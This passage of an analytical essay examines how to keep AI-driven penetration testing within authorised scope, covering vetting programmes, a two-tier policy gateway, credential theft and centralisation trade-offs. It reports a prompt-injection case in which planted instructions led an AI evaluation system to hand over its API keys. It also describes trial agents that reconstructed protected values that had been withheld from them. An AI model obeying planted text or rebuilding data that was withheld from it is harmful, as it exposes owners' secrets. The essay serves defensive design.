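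OpenAI has a comparable programme called Daybreak. Its Blue tier is for defensive work. The Red tier adds advanced security assessments and specialised hacking models, but individuals can't apply for it. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they are responsible for staying within their approved scope.

These programmes make GTG-1002's pretext much harder to use. Claiming to work for a security company would no longer be enough, because the applicant would need a registered organisation and evidence that a reviewer can check. But both providers examine the applicant and then largely rely on the applicant's word about each target. Neither provider's public rules describe a check with the target's owner before every test. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* lists defined testing scopes, logging and human oversight among the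 safeguards that may apply to its partner companies, depending on the work.

Qualifications are also weak evidence of what somebody will do with a model. Anthropic identified two computing students among the operators of another espionage campaign. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security role at another. A tester at an honest firm could also misuse the model.

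Only one of the misuse cases that Anthropic described in that September 2026 report involved its Fable or Mythos models, and that was a case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's output). This is mildly encouraging, but the report covers selected cases that Anthropic detected, so it can't show how often vetted users abuse their access. It also describes criminals seeking access through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One group tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

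### An insider who widens the scope

If the employee who prepares the refund test can also edit the scope, the gateway will let them run the test against the live shop. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway with a two-tier policy designed to prevent this. The owner of a data source writes a policy that sets the most any agent may do, and the builder of an agent can add a second policy that can only narrow the first.

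Only the owner's policy can create a permission. The gateway then combines the two by taking the stricter value of each setting. In the refund test, the shop's security department would set the ceiling, and the employee would write the policy for the test:

| Setting | Owner's ceiling | Employee's policy | What the gateway enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Staging shop | Staging shop and live shop | Staging shop |
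| Accounts | Three test accounts | One test account | One test account |
| Attempts | 500 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Actions | Send messages | Send messages, change orders | Send messages |

Millstone and colleagues prove that this works for any pair of well-formed policies. Let *S* be the owner's policy and *A* the builder's, and let *T* stand for the set of exchanges that a policy allows. Then

*T*(*S* with *A*) ⊆ *T*(*S*)

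The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. If the employee adds a restriction, it can only remove exchanges from the set. If the employee loosens the second policy, for example by allowing another test account, the set can grow, but never beyond the owner's ceiling. The credential sets a separate limit, so both the combined policy and the login must permit an exchange.

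The proof assumes that every call passes through the gateway and that the platform, not the agent, identifies the caller. The second assumption matters because an agent without its own policy gets every permission within the owner's ceiling. If the generator could hide its identity, it could avoid the employee's restrictions and regain access to all three accounts.

Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified version of the gateway with four models, in 3,621 trials against imitation business systems. A trial failed if protected data reached the agent or appeared exactly in its answer, or if a forbidden action took effect. In the main comparison, the failure rate fell from 57.6 to 0.2 percent. The agents also fulfilled fewer tasks, 60.9 percent instead of 79.1, although more tasks ended both safely and usefully. All of the researchers work for Redpanda Data, which runs a fuller version of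 the gateway in production. The trials varied the models and the attacks, but honest people always wrote the policies.

The separation does not prevent misuse if the person who writes the owner's policy is malicious. If *S* itself lists the live shop, attacks on the live shop belong to *T*(*S*), and the proof still holds. The theorem limits the builder relative to the ceiling but does not establish that the ceiling is legitimate. Millstone and colleagues exclude malicious policy authors from their claims. Automatic analysis can find rules that contradict each other or have no effect, but it would not catch a rule that authorises an attack on a rival, because such a rule is consistent.

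Two tiers therefore help against the insider only if someone other than the insider sets the ceiling. They don't stop an operator from attacking a rival, because that operator writes both policies. When a testing firm attacks another company's system, the system's owner should set the ceiling and the firm should only be able to add restrictions.

Changes to the ceiling need a second person's approval, though a reduction can take effect at once so that nobody has to wait to stop something dangerous. The approver of an extension should see exactly which systems, accounts and actions it would add, and the approval should cover only those additions. Redpanda's production gateway has a comparable approval for a single held request, which records the request's digest, the approver and the policy version. The simplified public version doesn't cancel a pending request when the policy changes, so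 an approver could be deciding under outdated rules. An attack gateway should cancel all pending approvals whenever the scope changes.

Two-person approval fails if the two people collude, if one person controls both accounts, or if the approver approves requests without reading them. An approver from the team that owns the target has more reason to read carefully than a colleague who shares the tester's deadline.

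### A customer who takes the attacks elsewhere

Suppose the shop hires a testing firm, which finds 20 messages that get past the refund limit. A shop employee could send those messages to other shops whose agents run on the same software. The employee would need only a customer account, and no gateway would block the messages.

Providers try to limit what leaves the system. Anthropic requires separate approval before a vetted firm uses its models for customers. In a managed service, the firm's staff run the model and give the customer only finished work that they have reviewed. The customer can't instruct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products that keep customers away from the model in the same way, but it doesn't yet accept products that let customers instruct the model freely. OpenAI bans its Daybreak users from reselling access or passing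 it on to customers, and in its partner programme the partner keeps the access.

These rules prevent a customer from ordering unlimited new attacks. They work less well for attacks the firm has already delivered. The shop's agent received all 20 as customer messages, so they are in the shop's conversation history even if the firm leaves them out of its report. The shop's developers also need the exact wording to reproduce the weakness and confirm they have fixed it.

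The firm has more control over material that this customer never received, such as attacks from tests of other companies and the generator's notes. It should keep each customer's log separate and never hand over a general library of attacks. If the weakness is in software that many shops use, the firm can tell the software's maker before delivering the full report. A stolen attack is much less useful once the maker has released a fix.

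### A thief with the operator's account

The separation protects better against a thief who logs in as the operator. The thief can start tests but can't copy the test account's login, because it stays in the broker. If the scope needs the owner's signature, the thief can't name a new target either. The thief can still use up the test's budget and, if the operator's account has access to the log, read old attacks there.

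Criminals seek out this kind of access. Anthropic explains that attackers can resell stolen AI credentials, use them at the victim's expense, and make their own activity look like the victim's. Suspected ShinyHunters members used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and a political activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

If a thief uses the operator's credentials, even a working recorder will log the thief's commands under the operator's name. The recorder should therefore also store the device, network address and login session behind each command, so that an investigator can tell the thief's commands from the operator's.

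For its two offensive tiers, Anthropic requires phishing-resistant login and, in its developer console, requires long-lived access keys to be turned off. Until 15 December 2026, the defensive tier still allows keys that expire within seven days. A seven-day limit would have shortened the three-week misuse if the thieves couldn't steal the replacement key. That limit would have been too slow in another ShinyHunters break-in, where the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Some malware also keeps collecting new login sessions after the victim resets the old ones. The operator therefore needs an alarm for unusual use and a way to suspend an account within minutes, and no single account should be able to widen the scope.

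### Permitted actions that add up to harm

GTG-1002's small tasks show the limits of judging one request at a time. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. They counted how many attack techniques from a standard catalogue each account had used and scored its risk from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 scored 100 but had used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones.

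Guru and colleagues conclude that the difference lay in how GTG-1002 linked the techniques together and let the AI carry out the sequence. Anthropic produced the score of 100 itself, partly from Claude's judgements, so it isn't an independent measurement. The count of techniques is harder to dispute, and it suggests that a list of permitted actions would have been a poor way to distinguish GTG-1002 from less dangerous users.

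In the refund test, the generator could use 50 conversations to ask how the agent handles lost parcels, late returns and small claims. Each question is in scope, but together the answers could show someone how to commit refund fraud.

Limits on totals catch some of these cases. Millstone and colleagues describe a rule that compares the history of actions with a threshold. The rule depends on a trustworthy record and on deciding requests one at a time. Suppose the limit on refunds is 200 euros, the agent has already paid 180, and two requests for 15 euros arrive together. If the gateway checks both against the old total, each seems to bring it to 195, so the gateway approves both and the agent ends up paying 210. Redpanda's production system has such a rule, but the public version doesn't run it and the trials didn't test it.

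A total also covers only what someone thought to count. In four of the trials, the gateway withheld a protected value, but the agent reconstructed it exactly from other information and included it in its final answer. In another trial, an agent learned something from the number of records that remained after filtering, which no limit on euros or messages would detect.

Someone therefore has to review whole tests and compare tests run by the same operator. An attacker can respond by spreading the work over several services. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only the part of GTG-1002's activity that went through Claude.

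### A compromised gateway and the concentration of trust

An intruder who controls the gateway can ignore the signed scope, request credentials from the broker and send false entries to the recorder. The remaining protections are outside the gateway, and they help only if the gateway's administrator account doesn't also control them. The live shop rejects the staging login, a firewall blocks other destinations, and the shop's conversation history provides a second record. Log digests already published outside the system make changes to entries from before the break-in detectable.

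An attacker may get in through an ordinary software update. *aiAuthZ* cites reports of an email package for AI agents that had 15 clean releases before its author added code to steal messages. It also cites tampered versions of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different AI models. Users downloaded those versions about 47,000 times in three hours. An operator who reviews each update before installing it would have had time to hear about the LiteLLM problem, but would have run older code a little longer.

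A serious objection to any central gateway is that it puts many secrets in one place and gives a few people the power to decide who gets attacked. Anthropic describes a criminal group, GTG-50020, that planted instructions in material processed by an AI vendor's automated evaluation system. The system handed over its credentials, including working keys for several AI providers. The group then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in four days. The vendor's system had hostile text and valuable keys in the same sandbox. A separate broker avoids that arrangement, but a central broker would have been an even more attractive target.

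A central gateway does, however, give defenders one place to inspect, limit and revoke access. Suppose ten teams each run their own gateway, and each gateway has an independent 5 percent chance of a break-in every year. The chance of at least one break-in in a year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If the teams share one gateway with the same 5 percent risk, a break-in is less likely but exposes all ten teams. The expected number of exposed teams is 0.5 a year in both cases.

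Centralisation reduces the expected exposure only if the shared gateway is better protected than the separate ones. That is plausible, since ten small teams are unlikely to all have good security staff. At equal risk, sharing is worse if losing all ten teams' secrets at once would do more than ten times the damage of losing one team's. If the shared gateway's risk were only 1 percent a year, sharing would be worse only if the damage were more than 50 times that of losing one team's secrets. The advantage of separate gateways also shrinks if they all run the same software, because a single bad update can compromise all of them.

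A central service can hold the policies and the list of revoked accounts, which lets it refuse tests, while each target's owner runs the broker for that target. The broker checks the signed authorisation itself before it releases a credential. An intruder in the central service could then block tests or approve bad ones, but couldn't log in to any target without its owner's broker. This doesn't protect a public chat agent that needs no special login, so the central service still has to limit the destinations it can reach.

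### Hosted services and self-hosted software

These controls can prevent misuse by an operator only if the operator can't remove them. An operator who downloads open-source testing software and runs it on a private machine can delete the gateway, connect the generator directly to a target and switch off the log. In that setting, the separation protects an operator who keeps it in place from a badly behaved generator, but it doesn't protect anyone else from the operator.

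GTG-50020 used components that a well-run test might also have. According to Anthropic, the group kept a scope file for each target and ran an open-source penetration-testing platform in containers, behind a local gateway to its AI models. But the platform attacked working systems that belonged to other people, and the scope files only listed what to attack next.

Much of the available software doesn't need modification to be misused. Of the twelve open-source tools that Pasquini and colleagues audited, five had no guardrails and two others had guardrails that were optional or configurable. Anthropic names PentAGI, one of the five, as an example of public software that provides much of the machinery behind campaigns like GTG-1002's.

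| Question | Hosted service | Self-hosted software |
|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the gateway? | The provider | The operator |
| Who can demand proof of permission? | The provider, before each test | Nobody, unless the supplier of the model does |
| What happens after misuse comes to light? | The provider can stop all deliveries | The operator still has working software |
| Who can read the attacks and the target's data? | The provider and the operator | The operator |
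| Whose secrets does a break-in expose? | Those of many customers | Those of one operator |

A hosted service protects outsiders better, but only if the provider uses its power to refuse tests. The provider earns money from tests, so it has a reason to accept a doubtful authorisation. Its staff could also misuse the system. An outside auditor should compare a sample of the provider's tests with the target owners' records of what they agreed to.

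Self-hosted software often still depends on a commercial model, whose supplier can close the account. Anthropic closed GTG-1002's Claude accounts, which ended the group's use of the model even though it ran its own attack software. This control is weaker when operators use stolen keys, and it does not work when they run a downloaded model on their own hardware.

Self-hosting the gateway is reasonable for the refund test because the shop owns the target, has no wish to attack anyone else, and avoids disclosing its weaknesses or handing its credentials to another company. A firm that tests other people's systems should have to use a gateway that it can't alter. If it hosts its own, the target's owner should at least control the broker and keep an independent copy of the log, since the firm could have changed both the gateway software and its log.
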